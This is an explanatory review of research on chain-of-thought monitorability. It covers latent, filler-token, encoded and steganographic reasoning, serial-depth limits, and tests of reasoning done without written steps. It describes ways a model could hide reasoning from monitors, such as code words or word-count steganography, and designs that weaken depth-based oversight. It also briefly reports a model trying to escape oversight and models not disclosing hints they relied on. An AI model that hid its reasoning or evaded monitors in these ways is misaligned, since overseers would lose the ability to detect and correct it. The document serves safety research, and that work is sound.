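# Unwritten and encoded reasoning in AI models, and whether readable reasoning should be required

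## What a model writes when it reasons, and what it may leave unwritten

A chain of thought (CoT) is the text that a large language model writes before it answers or acts. It may contain trial calculations, false starts and plans, mostly in ordinary language. Developers and safety researchers read it, or have a second model read it, to look for errors and signs of intended misbehaviour. This works only to the extent that the text contains the reasoning that matters and a reader can understand it. But part of a model's computation is never written down, and a model may use words in ways that no reader can follow.

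The problem became a public dispute in September 2026, after OpenAI launched its model GPT-6 Astra. TNW (2026), a technology news site, reported that when Astra tried to escape oversight, its reasoning was harder to monitor than the previous model's. OpenAI calls this an open research priority. Other reports, which OpenAI has not confirmed, claimed that the company had deliberately limited visibility into the model's reasoning to gain capability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". People on both sides of the dispute had co-written a position paper on the subject in July 2025, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues).

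### How a model produces text

A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Verdun and Marks, 2026) gives the dimensions of one large model, DeepSeek V3. It has a vocabulary of about 129,000 tokens. The model turns each input token into a list of about 7,000 numbers and passes the list through 60 layers. Each layer revises the list, partly through attention, which draws on the lists at earlier positions in the text. The list at a given position and layer is the model's internal state there. The final layer's state at the last position is used to compute a probability for each token in the vocabulary, and the software uses these probabilities to pick the next token. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass.

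The new token then joins the input and the next forward pass begins. Later positions can use the internal states of earlier ones, but each layer can use only what the layers below it have computed. A result computed near the top layer can therefore reach the bottom layer only as a written token. For this reason, Korbak and colleagues compare the written text to working memory, and a long enough chain of dependent steps has to pass through it.

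When a model picks one token out of 129,000, the choice conveys at most about 17 bits, while the internal states behind it comprise some 420,000 numbers at that token's position alone. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) give this difference as a reason to expect reasoning that needs no chain of thought at all.

Training does little to keep the text readable. Developers first train a model to predict the next token in a large body of human writing, which gives it a strong tendency to use words as people do. To make a reasoning model, they add reinforcement learning. The model writes a CoT and then an answer to a problem, a program or another model scores the result, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The score usually depends only on the outcome. Korbak and colleagues point out that the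 CoT is then much like an internal state, because training shapes it only through its contribution to the final answer.

This can help oversight, because a model under no pressure to make its CoT look respectable may write down intentions that training penalises in its answers. But a correct answer gets the same reward whether the text before it was clear or garbled. Some developers also score the reasoning itself for its length, style or valid steps. This process supervision could keep the text orderly, but it could also make it a poorer record of how the model reached its decision.

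### One question answered four ways

Brauer and colleagues asked DeepSeek V3 questions such as "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?" Mozart died at 35, so the answer is 128. A model needs the number 35 to work this out, but that number appears in neither the question nor the answer.

With readable steps, the model writes "Mozart died at 35. 35 plus 93 is 128." Once it has written "35", it can use that number as input in later passes and has only the addition left to do. A person checking the work can see the same number.

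The model can also answer immediately. It must then retrieve the age and add 93 before writing anything, so the intermediate step exists only in its internal states. This is latent reasoning, and what a model can do without writing out its steps is its no-CoT capability. DeepSeek V3 got 54% of questions of this type right. Nobody can tell from the answer "128" alone whether the model calculated, remembered or guessed it.

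Putting 100 or more dots between the question and the answer raised the figure to about 72%. These dots, called filler tokens, are the same for every question, so they hold no information about Mozart. But each dot occupies a position with its own internal states in all 60 layers, and the model can store the 35 there for use at later positions. The reasoning is still latent, but the model has more positions in which to do it. Counting sequences and the alphabet worked about as well as dots, while scrambled versions of them scored roughly ten points lower.

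Baherwani and colleagues found gains from filler in many of the 13 models they tested. They warn against crediting all of the gain to extra computation, because added tokens also shift positions and attention patterns. In one of their multiplication tests, the gain remained even when the filler positions had no access to the question. The effect is also fairly new. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) reported that the commercial models Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better on common benchmarks with filler than without.

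The remaining way is to write text whose meaning is hidden. Suppose a model has come to use "zil" for three and "mur" for five. It writes "zil mur", reads that back as 35, and answers 128. This is encoded reasoning, because the model uses the text to reach its answer but a reader can't understand it. The reader can still see that something is odd. Suppose instead that the model writes "Roses need sun. They bloom best in June." The text seems to be about gardening, but the sentences have three and five words, and the model recovers 35 from those counts.

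Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026), in *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*, reserve the term steganographic reasoning for this case, in which a model reasons about one topic in text that appears to be about another. They distinguish it from steganographic messaging, in which a model hides a value it already has. If the model had worked out 128 internally and then only recorded the 35 in its word counts, the text about roses would contain a hidden message but no reasoning.

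An earlier paper, *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning* (Roger and Greenblatt, 2023), defined "encoded reasoning" differently, as steps concealed in normal-looking text. Roger and Greenblatt trained GPT-3.5-Turbo to open its answers with one of 18 stock sentences, each standing for the year of a US presidential election. For example, a bland remark about considering the question stood for 1972. The model needed the year to infer a user's politics and flatter them, and it did this better with the code than a model that answered directly. A control model that opened with a random choice among the same sentences did no better than the one that answered directly, so the benefit came from which sentence the model wrote and not from the additional tokens.

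Text is load-bearing when the answer depends on it in this way. *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision* (2025) uses this property to distinguish steganographic reasoning from internalised reasoning, in which the model computes while it writes but the particular words do not matter. A researcher can test whether text is load-bearing by altering it. If the researcher deletes one word from the second sentence about roses, a model that relies on the counts will read 34 and answer 127.

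| Between question and answer | Where the 35 sits | What a reader sees | Effect of altering the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Mozart died at 35" | In the words | The step itself | Changes the answer, if the model relies on the words |
| Nothing (latent) | In internal states | Only the answer | No text to alter |
| A row of dots (latent, with filler) | In internal states, including those at the dots | Dots | Little, if other orderly filler replaces them |
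| "zil mur" (encoded) | In the code words | Something odd | Changes the answer |
| Two sentences on roses (steganographic) | In the word counts | An ordinary remark | Changes the answer |

In practice, encoded reasoning may look more like jargon than a cipher. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (Schulz and colleagues, 2025) says it could take the form of a new language, subtle choices of wording, or concepts foreign to human thought. The closest real example it gives is OpenAI's model o3, whose chain of thought used unusual terms in non-standard ways, enough to form a dialect. Schulz and colleagues know of no production model that reasons steganographically.

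### Legibility, faithfulness and monitorability

Legibility is how well a reader can understand the written reasoning. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) score it from 0 to 4 based on whether a person with the user's language skills could follow the text. Confused or mistaken reasoning can still score 4. They score completeness separately, as coverage. A flawless derivation written in Chinese in reply to an English question would get 0 for legibility and 4 for coverage.

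Faithfulness is how far the written reasoning reflects what produced the answer. Emmons and colleagues hold that no one can measure it directly, because no one can yet fully interpret a model's internal computation as reasoning. Researchers therefore look for signs of unfaithfulness. Brauer and colleagues cite experiments in which reasoning models relied on hints planted in the prompt and, in many settings, disclosed this less than 20% of the time. Their explanations were legible but left out what had decided the answer. Reasoning can also be faithful but illegible. For example, "zil mur" faithfully records the step it encodes but means nothing to a reader.

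Monitorability is how well an observer can infer relevant facts about a model's behaviour from what the observer can see, so it depends on who or what is observing. A monitor that translates can read the Chinese derivation even though someone who knows only English can't. A monitor with access to the model's internal states may be able to decode even real ciphers, a possibility that *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability* (2025) investigates.

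A faithful text may not be a monitorable one. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, tested this on 14-, 32- and 70-billion-parameter models that analysed computer code for security flaws. In the smallest model, they found an internal signal associated with the written step "this code has a vulnerability". Removing the signal changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for random interventions of the same kind.

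They then gave a jury of three OpenAI models the code, the reasoning, the final answer and the correct answer, and asked whether each analysis was correct, partly correct or incorrect. For the smallest model, the jury was right 42% of the time, less than the 53% it would have scored by always replying "correct". In one case the model claimed that null characters inside a string would make a program write past the end of its memory. The jury accepted this, but human experts rejected it because the functions involved all stop at the first null character. Two people given the same materials agreed moderately well, so the problem was the jury's competence. The evidence on the other side is weak, though, because the effect on verdicts falls just short of conventional significance (p = 0.051) and Li and colleagues do not claim to have shown that the reasoning was faithful. The jury was also grading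 technical work, which is a different task from detecting bad intent.

In their other experiment, a planted note said that an expert endorsed a wrong answer, and the model often switched to it. Most of the CoTs mentioned the expert, but seven attempts to locate the note's influence inside the model failed, so it remains unclear whether the CoTs were faithful. A monitor given the question, the reasoning and the correct answer correctly identified whether the note had swayed the model in all 22 test cases. A simple rule that used only the final answer did just as well. A monitor can therefore do well without any help from the CoT, so a developer's good monitoring results don't by themselves prove that readable reasoning is valuable.

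### What a norm of legibility might mean

The demand that AI reasoning be readable can fall on different parties, but most of the policy debate places it on developers. Korbak and colleagues recommended that developers measure how monitorable their models are, publish the results and weigh them before training or deploying a system. A company could fail in such a duty by adopting a design that reasons without words, or by training that pushes the chain of thought away from ordinary language, but not because its model gave one opaque answer about Mozart.

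The demand for readable reasoning can also be a standard for trusting what an AI concludes. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) want AI systems to supply an audit trail for their claims, much like the methods section of a scientific paper. The trail should faithfully set out the reasoning and state the conditions under which the conclusion would no longer hold. *ReFIne* (2025) is stricter and counts a reasoning model as trustworthy only if its trace is readable and faithful and the model soundly estimates its own reliability. If a model falls short, users should withhold belief or check the conclusion by other means. The Mozart answer, for example, can be checked with an encyclopaedia and a calculator. The standard matters most where no such check exists. Marchal and colleagues expect that once AI systems know more than people in important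 fields, evaluators will have to judge the quality of the process instead of the outputs.

Finally, legibility can be part of the honesty expected of the model itself. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes the character the company intends for its Claude models and plays a role in training them. The document, written primarily for Claude to read, says Claude should hold "high standards of honesty". By such a standard, answering "128" at once deceives nobody, and neither does a row of dots. The sentences about roses would be deceptive, and so would a tidy derivation that the model made up afterwards. A duty on the developer to keep reasoning legible would divide these cases differently, because a model that answers everything at once can be completely honest and still leave a monitor no reasoning to read.

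Evidence of unwritten or encoded reasoning is relevant to these norms only under certain conditions. For a duty on developers, the hidden part must be able to carry reasoning that matters, such as a plan to deceive or sabotage, which is far more than adding 93 to a remembered number. Readable text must also let monitors catch what they would otherwise miss, and developers must be able to preserve it without an unacceptable loss of capability. Even then, the findings could weaken the case for a rule about text if models can plan harm entirely in their internal states, or strengthen it if models have to write such plans down and training is making the writing harder to read. The evidence matters for trust only if the missing steps would change a careful reader's verdict on the conclusion, and for honesty only if the model has enough control over its CoT for a misleading one to count as its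 own doing.

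## Theory: how much a model can compute without writing

Whether a model can plan harm entirely in its internal states depends partly on how many dependent steps it can take before it has to write. A step is dependent when it needs the result of an earlier one. In the Mozart question, the addition depends on the age at death, so a model has to find the age first. The longest chain of dependent steps in a computation is its serial depth. The architecture of an ordinary language model limits this depth, and anyone who knows the architecture can calculate the limit without running the model.

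### Sixty layers, ten dots, ten words

In a model with 60 layers, information moves up from layer to layer within a forward pass. It can also move from an earlier position in the text to a later one, but attention at each layer uses only the output of the layer below, so each such move uses up a layer too. If the model answers at once, the longest path from the question to the answer passes through 60 layers.

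If we put ten dots between the question and the answer, nothing the model computes can change the input at those positions, because the dots are fixed in advance. A result computed at layer 20 above the third dot can reach the answer's position only at layer 21 or higher, which leaves at most 40 layers. The longest route is still 60 layers. The model gains ten more columns of internal states that work side by side, which *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) describes as parallel width.

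Suppose instead that the model writes ten tokens of its own. Each token is the output of one pass and an input to the next. Ten passes produce the tokens and an eleventh produces the answer, so the route from input to answer can be as long as 11 × 60 = 660 layers. It reaches that length only if every token depends on the one before. A written token also carries far less information to the next pass than an internal state would.

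Layers are a rough unit because engineers can disagree about what counts as one. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, break the computation into simple operations on one or two numbers and count the steps on the longest path. Adding eight numbers takes three steps in sequence, because adding them in pairs leaves four numbers, then two, then one. Adding n numbers takes about log₂ n steps. They define opaque serial depth as the length of the longest path that passes through no interpretable intermediate result, such as a written token.

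For a transformer with L layers, internal states of D numbers and a text of T tokens, opaque serial depth grows at most in proportion to L × (log T + log D). Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate an upper bound of 11,322 + 20 log₂ T for Google's Gemma 3 27B. For the longest text the model accepts, the bound is 11,662, and text length contributes only about 3% of that. The true depth could be lower, because there might be a shallower way to arrange the same computation, and finding the shallowest one is generally intractable.

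### A running sum and a shell game

A limit on depth matters only for problems that a model can't split into parts and solve in parallel. Complexity theorists classify problems by the circuits that can solve them. The class TC0 contains the problems that circuits of one fixed depth can solve for inputs of any length, using a number of gates that grows no faster than a polynomial in the input length. A gate may take a majority vote over any number of inputs, so these circuits are good at counting. Merrill and Sabharwal proved in 2023 that one forward pass of a transformer can solve only problems in TC0. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) builds on that result.

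A running sum belongs to TC0. Schulz and colleagues give models a stream of numbers and ask for the total modulo 3, the remainder after dividing by three. The order of the numbers makes no difference, so a model can count in parallel how many leave a remainder of one and how many leave two.

Their other task is a shell game. A ball starts under one of five cups, a series of moves rearranges the cups, and the model must say where the ball ends up. The order of the moves matters, so counting how often each one occurs is not enough. Suppose the ball starts in place 1. One move rotates the first three cups, sending the cup in place 1 to place 2, 2 to 3, and 3 to 1. Another swaps the cups in places 1 and 2, and those in places 3 and 4. Rotating first takes the ball to place 2 and then back to place 1, while swapping first takes it to place 2 and then to place 3.

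The shell game is among the hardest problems in the class NC1, whose circuits use two-input gates and have a depth that can grow with the logarithm of the input length. Most theorists believe that some NC1 problems lie outside TC0, although nobody has proved it. If they are right, no fixed transformer can follow shell games of every length in a single pass, however it is trained. A model can avoid this limit by writing down the ball's position after each move, because each pass then has to compute only one move.

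Adding blank tokens, such as dots, doesn't remove the limit on what a transformer can compute without writing out its reasoning. In *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) proved that a transformer with a polynomial number of blank tokens can solve every problem in TC0 and no others. Their proof uses a slightly idealised form of attention, but *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) extends the analysis to several types of attention and model widths.

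Pfau and colleagues had already built a task on which the additional width helps. The model receives a list of items, each a short string of digits, and must determine whether any three sum to zero modulo 10 in every digit position. One dot can hold the sum of one pair, and the next layer can check every pair against every remaining item. A small four-layer model solved the task perfectly with dots and failed without them. Learning to use the dots was difficult and required training examples whose written steps could all be done in parallel. The model did not learn to use them from examples in which later steps depended on earlier results.

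He and colleagues tested the other side of the theory with a harder version of the shell game, in which the model must give the whole arrangement out of 60 possible ones. Small transformers that had learned to write out every step scored 100% on games of up to 128 moves. When the researchers replaced the finished steps with filler, random tokens or a template, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the 1.7% expected from guessing.

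### Long games and short ones

These theorems concern inputs of unlimited length, but real problems are finite. A fixed model may fail on sufficiently long games and still handle every game anyone would play.

A model can combine rearrangements in pairs, like the eight numbers above. It can merge moves 1 and 2 into a single rearrangement while it merges 3 and 4, then merge the results, and so on. Each round halves the number of rearrangements, so a game of 64 moves takes six rounds, and the depth required grows only with the logarithm of the game's length. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, give a transformer construction for a broad family of problems that includes the shell game. With it, 32 layers are enough for inputs of length 107 and 80 layers for about 440,000, which is four more layers for each doubling of the length.

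The 60-layer model in the example is therefore not limited to 60 moves. When He and colleagues trained small models to play without a written chain, models with 2, 4 and 8 layers could follow about 8, 30 and 110 moves respectively. The researchers gave the models the correct arrangement after every move during training.

Large language models fall far short of what such constructions permit. The same researchers described the harder game in words to Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The largest model got 62% of four-move games right with its full chain of thought, but no model exceeded 3% at any length with no chain or with filler in its place. The models did just as badly on a version that amounts to adding numbers modulo 60, which a single pass can do in principle, so the theorem does not explain the failure. They had not learned to do either task in their internal states, but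 a differently trained model might.

A task can lie outside TC0 because of a few rare, hard inputs, even if a model that answers at once gets nearly all the others right. He and colleagues therefore define a task's ceiling as the best average accuracy that any circuit of fixed depth can achieve, and they count a task as serial only if its ceiling stays below 100% as inputs grow. They can state the ceiling for the shell game, but nobody knows it for the mathematics problems on which developers test models. Four open models lost 52 to 82 percentage points of accuracy on such problems when the researchers erased their chains of thought. That shows how much these models relied on the text, but not whether every model would have to.

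### The necessity argument

The case for relying on chain-of-thought monitoring depends heavily on serial depth. Korbak and colleagues distinguish a model's propensity to reason in writing, which training could change, from the necessity of doing so when a task exceeds what the model can do internally. *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner and colleagues, 2025) makes a related distinction between reasoning as computation, which the model needs to reach its answer, and reasoning as rationalisation, which justifies an answer the model could have reached anyway.

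A model that writes "Mozart died at 35" in its reasoning may be rationalising, since DeepSeek V3 can often give Mozart's age at death without writing any reasoning first. But a model that correctly follows a sufficiently long shell game must be using the text it writes to keep track. The necessity argument applies this to misbehaviour. If a harmful plan takes more serial steps than the model can fit between one token and the next, some of the planning has to appear in the text, where a monitor can catch it.

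Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe how Emmons, Jenner and colleagues stress-tested this argument. They chose tasks that a model could do well only with a chain of thought, then looked for prompts that would let it do them well without a monitor noticing. The models struggled to perform well and avoid detection at the same time. If the argument holds, then as Schulz and colleagues point out, an overseer who sees that some reasoning is absent from the text could conclude that the model isn't using an ability that requires it.

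The argument requires that the harmful task needs many serial steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite a 1987 result that gives this some theoretical support. Under widely believed conjectures, circuits of logarithmic depth cannot solve the general problem of planning a sequence of actions in a Markov decision process, a standard model of decisions with uncertain outcomes. But this is again a result about a whole class of problems at growing sizes, and a particular plan may be short. Korbak and colleagues think that sabotage, or a model copying itself out of its developer's control, probably takes extended reasoning because it involves planning ahead and avoiding detection. They leave open whether the most serious harms in general require difficult reasoning. A model with authority over something important might do great damage with one simple decision, and inserting a known flaw into a program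 could take less sequential thought than finding one.

Long stretches of innocent text do not necessarily help the monitor either. Suppose a model writes a thousand tokens of sound analysis while considering something else internally. If the tokens reveal nothing about the hidden topic, they work as filler for it. The model gets a thousand columns of internal states in which to work on the hidden question, but no more than 60 layers in sequence. The theory thus limits how long a hidden chain of reasoning can be, but allows a great deal of shallow work alongside the innocent text.

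The argument also requires that a reader can understand the text, which the mathematics does not guarantee. The theorems of He and colleagues hold whether or not the chain of thought is readable or faithful. A model could track the shell game in the code words "zil" and "mur" just as well as in English. The limit on depth implies that a model doing long reasoning must write text it relies on, but that text could still be encoded.

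The reason to expect readable text is that models first learn to predict human writing. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this a good reason as long as other training pressures are weaker, and they note that reinforcement learning on difficult problems is one such pressure. They also cite theoretical work showing that transformers can support steganographic computation that no observer could detect, and they expect deliberate fine-tuning for it to succeed eventually. The necessity argument therefore needs evidence about what models learn to do with text, which a calculation of depth can't provide.

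A monitor that judges a chain of thought in a single pass can itself do only a little serial computation. He and colleagues show that it can check a chain only when each step follows from the input and a few earlier steps by a short calculation. If the text skips a long serial computation, such a monitor can't reconstruct it. A monitor that writes out its own reasoning can do more serial computation.

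### Designs that raise the limit

All of this assumes that information can get from the top layers back to the bottom only as a written token. Several newer designs provide another route.

A model with recurrent depth passes its internal states through the same layers several times before it writes a token. If a 60-layer model runs its whole stack four times, it computes each token through 240 layers in sequence. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) observes that looping is not alarming in itself, because a 60-layer model run twice is about as deep as an ordinary 120-layer model. But a developer can add loops without adding parameters, and some designs vary the number of loops with the difficulty of the problem.

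Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer with blank tokens can solve problems thought to lie outside TC0 even if the number of loops grows only with the logarithm of the input length. One such problem is deciding whether a path connects two points in a network. Solving these problems through a chain of thought would require the number of written tokens to grow faster than the logarithm. A developer could therefore see looping as the more efficient way to get depth, regardless of any measured gains in performance.

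Continuous latent reasoning removes written tokens from the reasoning. In COCONUT, a design that Hao and colleagues at Meta introduced in 2024, the model feeds its final internal state back into the first layer as its next input. Each latent step adds another full pass through the model to a chain of reasoning that no reader can see. With a fixed number of steps, the computation is still shallow in the sense of the theorems, but a developer can let the number grow with the problem, just as models write longer chains of thought for harder questions.

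| 60-layer model | Most layers in sequence | Longest stretch without readable text |
|---|---|---|
| Answers at once | 60 | 60 |
| Ten dots, then answers | 60 | 60 |
| Ten written tokens, then answers | 660 | 60 |
| Ten written tokens, four loops per pass | 2,640 | 240 |
| Ten latent steps, then answers | 660 | 660 |
| 1,000 latent steps, then answers | 60,060 | 60,060 |

Whether a limit on loops bounds the hidden depth depends on which cached states each loop can read. To avoid repeating work, a model keeps a cache of the internal states that attention reads from earlier positions. In an ordinary model, each layer reads only cached states from its own level. Some looped designs share the cache between loops, so an early loop at one position can read what a late loop produced at the previous position. MBaert (2026), in the forum post *Recurrent KV-cache sharing may undermine the bounded-depth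 argument for CoT monitorability*, points out that information then flows downwards without passing through a token, and Sheffield and colleagues agree that depth in such a design grows with every token in the text. A cap on loops per token would not prevent this, so MBaert finds OpenAI's assurance about the depth of GPT-6 Astra incomplete.

Other forms of recurrence make less difference than they appear to. Mamba, an alternative to the transformer, carries a hidden state from each token to the next, which looks like an unlimited hidden chain. But the same calculation can be arranged in parallel with a modest increase in depth, so Sheffield and colleagues count Mamba models as only moderately deeper than comparable transformers. Stored memories can matter far more. Brown-Cohen and colleagues find that if a model saves internal states from one task and builds on them in the next, the number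 of layers and tokens no longer limits the hidden depth.

These figures all depend on what counts as readable. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) gives depth calculations for a model that drafts many tokens at once and revises them over a series of steps. The upper bound on its depth is 28.6 times that of the corresponding ordinary model if the intermediate states are unreadable, and 1.1 times if they are readable.

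Sheffield and colleagues, most of them at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, propose a rule to settle such cases. An intermediate output counts as a break in the hidden chain only if the model first learned to produce it by imitating material that people can understand, such as text or code. It does not count if developers added new symbols without such an origin or retrained the model to treat the tokens as another kind of data. By this measure, no open model that reasons in written text has a depth above 17,000. Depth has grown slowly in recent years, so doubling it through loops would equal years of ordinary growth.

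With the rule, a developer can calculate the depth of a planned model before training it. Sheffield and colleagues make this possible by leaving out how ordinary training later changes the text, so a model's measured depth would stay the same even if reinforcement learning turned its chain of thought into gibberish.

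## Tests of what models answer with written reasoning switched off

A depth calculation gives the most that a model could do before it writes anything. To measure how much a particular model actually does, researchers ask it questions and make it answer immediately. Models that write out their reasoning by default need a workaround. Brauer and colleagues gave Kimi K2.5, an open reasoning model, an empty reasoning section that was already closed. Reasoning can't be switched off in Google's Gemini 3 Pro, so Ryan Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, wrote the start of the model's replies and marked any that included reasoning as wrong.

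A test with written reasoning switched off produces only a right or wrong answer, so much of the work is making sure that a right answer reflects unwritten reasoning.

### Shortcuts

The question "What is the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands?" appears to require two hops, first to France and then to Paris, but a model can answer it without identifying France. Texts about the Eiffel Tower often mention Paris, so a model that simply associates the two will answer correctly. Guessing can also work, since a model that always replies "English" may do quite well if the questions ask for the native language of various novelists.

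A careful test leaves out questions whose subject and answer probably appeared together in the training text, and questions a model could often get right by guessing a common answer. It also checks whether the model knows each fact on its own, so that a missing fact isn't mistaken for a failure to combine facts. A model's latent composability is the share of questions it answers correctly among those whose individual facts it knows.

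Suppose a model gets 18 of 100 two-hop questions right. When asked about each fact separately, it gets both facts right for 60 of the 100 questions, including 15 of the 18 it answered correctly. Its latent composability is 15 out of 60, or 25%. The other three correct answers were probably guesses or shortcuts, because the model got at least one of the facts wrong when asked separately.

Nobody outside the company can search a commercial model's training data, so ruling out answers that appeared there is always partly guesswork. Balesni and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* by fine-tuning models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on made-up facts and then asking two-hop questions about them. The models failed to combine two made-up facts, but they could combine a made-up fact with one they already knew. For example, a model might learn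 in fine-tuning that an invented woman lives in Norway and then name the capital of her country. No text could have supplied that answer, so such a success is good evidence of latent reasoning. The failures are harder to interpret, because a fact learned in brief fine-tuning may not be available to the model in the same way as one that appeared in thousands of training documents.

With enough training, a model can learn to combine invented facts too. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained small GPT-2-type models from scratch on the relationships among 500 invented people. The training text stated each individual fact, such as who Jennifer's instructor was. It also included questions such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?", with answers but no working. The test used questions the models had not seen.

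After training on about 20,000 two-hop questions, half of all the possible ones, a model answered the others with 99.9% accuracy. A new model trained on the same number of three-hop questions reached 2.5%. Learning three hops took ten times as many questions, and learning four took a hundred times as many, or two million.

The main obstacle was the number of possible relation sequences, not the length of the chain. Each person had 20 relations, so a four-hop question could follow any of 160,000 sequences. When Yao and colleagues allowed only one relation at each of the first two steps, the model learned to answer four-hop questions from the original 20,000 questions. Teaching the shorter chains first also reduced the data needed, but longer chains still required more.

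Older large models are also poor at questions of this sort, as one might expect, since ordinary text probably contains few of them. Even in its best set-up, GPT-4 got 9.7% of Greenblatt's two-hop questions right and 3.9% of his three-hop questions.

### Pushkin, Nebraska and goldenrod

Greenblatt used natural facts but chained together unrelated ones. In one question, the model has to name the state flower of the Nth US state to join the union, where N is Alexander Pushkin's age at death. Pushkin died at 37, Nebraska was the 37th state, and its flower is the goldenrod. Probably few documents mention Pushkin and goldenrod together.

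He also chose question types for which always giving the most common answer would score below 5%, and he avoided steps that a model can skip. For example, "17th US president" is practically another name for Andrew Johnson, so a question that starts from that phrase has one fewer hop than it appears to.

Claude Opus 4.5 got 99.7% of the single facts right, and 96.8% of the chained questions when it could reason in writing. Its score without written reasoning is therefore almost the same as its latent composability, and hardly any of its failures come from not knowing the facts.

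When answering immediately, Gemini 3 Pro got 46% of the two-hop questions and 18% of the three-hop questions right. Claude Opus 4 got 17% and 5%. No model did much better than chance on four-hop questions. Opus 4.5 did worse than Opus 4, so the ability doesn't improve with every release.

How a question's steps fit together makes a large difference to whether a model can answer it without written reasoning. In January 2023 the AI researcher Leo Gao predicted that language models would keep struggling to combine facts without a chain of thought. He set up a prediction market on whether a model could, by 2026, give the sum of uranium's atomic number and Euler's age at death (92 + 76 = 168). A model can recall both numbers at the same time and then only has to add them. Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro the question 128 times each, and both were right every time.

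Gao's harder question asks which element has an atomic number equal to Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube. The sum is 82, so the answer is lead. The facts are easy, but the model can't look up the element until it has the sum. Opus 4.5 got this wrong all 128 times, and Gemini 3 Pro was right 20% of the time. Greenblatt then built larger sets of both kinds of question. Opus 4.5 got 85.7% on those asking for the sum of two facts and 7.3% on those asking for the element with that atomic number.

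A limit on serial depth would produce roughly this result, but it can't be the whole explanation. In another version of the test, Greenblatt put a table for each step into the prompt, so that the model could find every fact by matching words instead of recalling it. When he also repeated the tables and the problem, Opus 4.5 answered all of the two-hop and three-hop questions correctly, and more than 75% of the four-hop questions. The same layers can therefore take four steps in a row. Opus 4.5 seems to lack a way to recall a fact from memory when the fact it needs is determined only partway through the forward pass.

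### Filler tokens, from 2023 to 2026

The first tests of filler found that it did not help models. In 2023 Tamera Lanham and colleagues replaced Claude's chain of thought with dots and saw no benefit. Sachan (2023) followed this up at Redwood Research in *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens*, for instance by having a model produce "a b c d e" before it solved a maths problem. The filler did not improve the performance of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 or Claude 2.

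The results for GPT-4 were less clear. A commenter on Sachan's post suggested that filler might help GPT-4 on a set of school maths problems only because the odd text made the model treat an easy-looking question as a difficult one. If so, a model could gain from filler without using it to work anything out.

Pfau and colleagues pointed out that these early tests might not have used the kind of question that filler can help with. They trained a small model on a task where filler should help, which was finding triples of items in a list that sum to zero. The advantage from the filler dots grew as the lists lengthened to 12 items. The models without dots still did worse, even after five times as many training steps.

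A second task in the same paper shows another way filler can help. The model has to count the pairs of items that sum to zero, but the researchers shifted every digit by an offset that appears only at the end of the input. Because a model reads from left to right, it processes the items before it reaches the offset needed to decode them. Filler after the offset gives it positions at which to process the items again, and with this the model reached 94%. The same difficulty arises whenever someone pastes in a long document and puts the question after it.

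These models had learned to use filler from examples written for that purpose. Pfau and colleagues therefore concluded that the language models of the time were unlikely to benefit from filler, though their architecture didn't rule it out.

Less than two years later, Greenblatt found large gains in commercial models. After each question he added the numbers from 1 to 300.

| | Two hops, no filler | Two hops, 300 numbers | Three hops, no filler | Three hops, 300 numbers |
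|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |

Repeating the question several times worked about as well as adding filler numbers. On Gao's question about the element, filler raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 20% to 80%.

The Gemini results are less certain because Greenblatt reached the model through an intermediary service, and the model might sometimes have reasoned in text that the service didn't pass on. He puts the chance that this seriously inflated the results at a bit less than 10%. He had capped replies at 20 tokens, which leaves little room for reasoning, and raising the cap made no substantial difference. The model's near-chance score on four-hop questions is also evidence against hidden reasoning, because those questions are easy with written reasoning.

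Scores also depend on which facts the questions use. Greenblatt made an easier two-hop set from steps he expected models to know best, such as finding an element by its atomic number. With filler, Opus 4 scored 31% on the main set and 52% on the easier one, while Gemini 3 Pro dropped from 60% to 53%. He tentatively suggests that Gemini is unusually good at recalling who won which award, which only the main set tests.

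Brauer and colleagues found the effect in open models, where other researchers can check it. The gain was largest on small systems of equations, which need no outside facts. DeepSeek V3 went from 31% to 61% on these, and Kimi K2 went from 18% to 36%. On sums of two remembered numbers, DeepSeek V3 gained only three points. Qwen 3 480B gained four points on a task about the last letter of a name and nothing on addition, so size alone doesn't give a model this ability.

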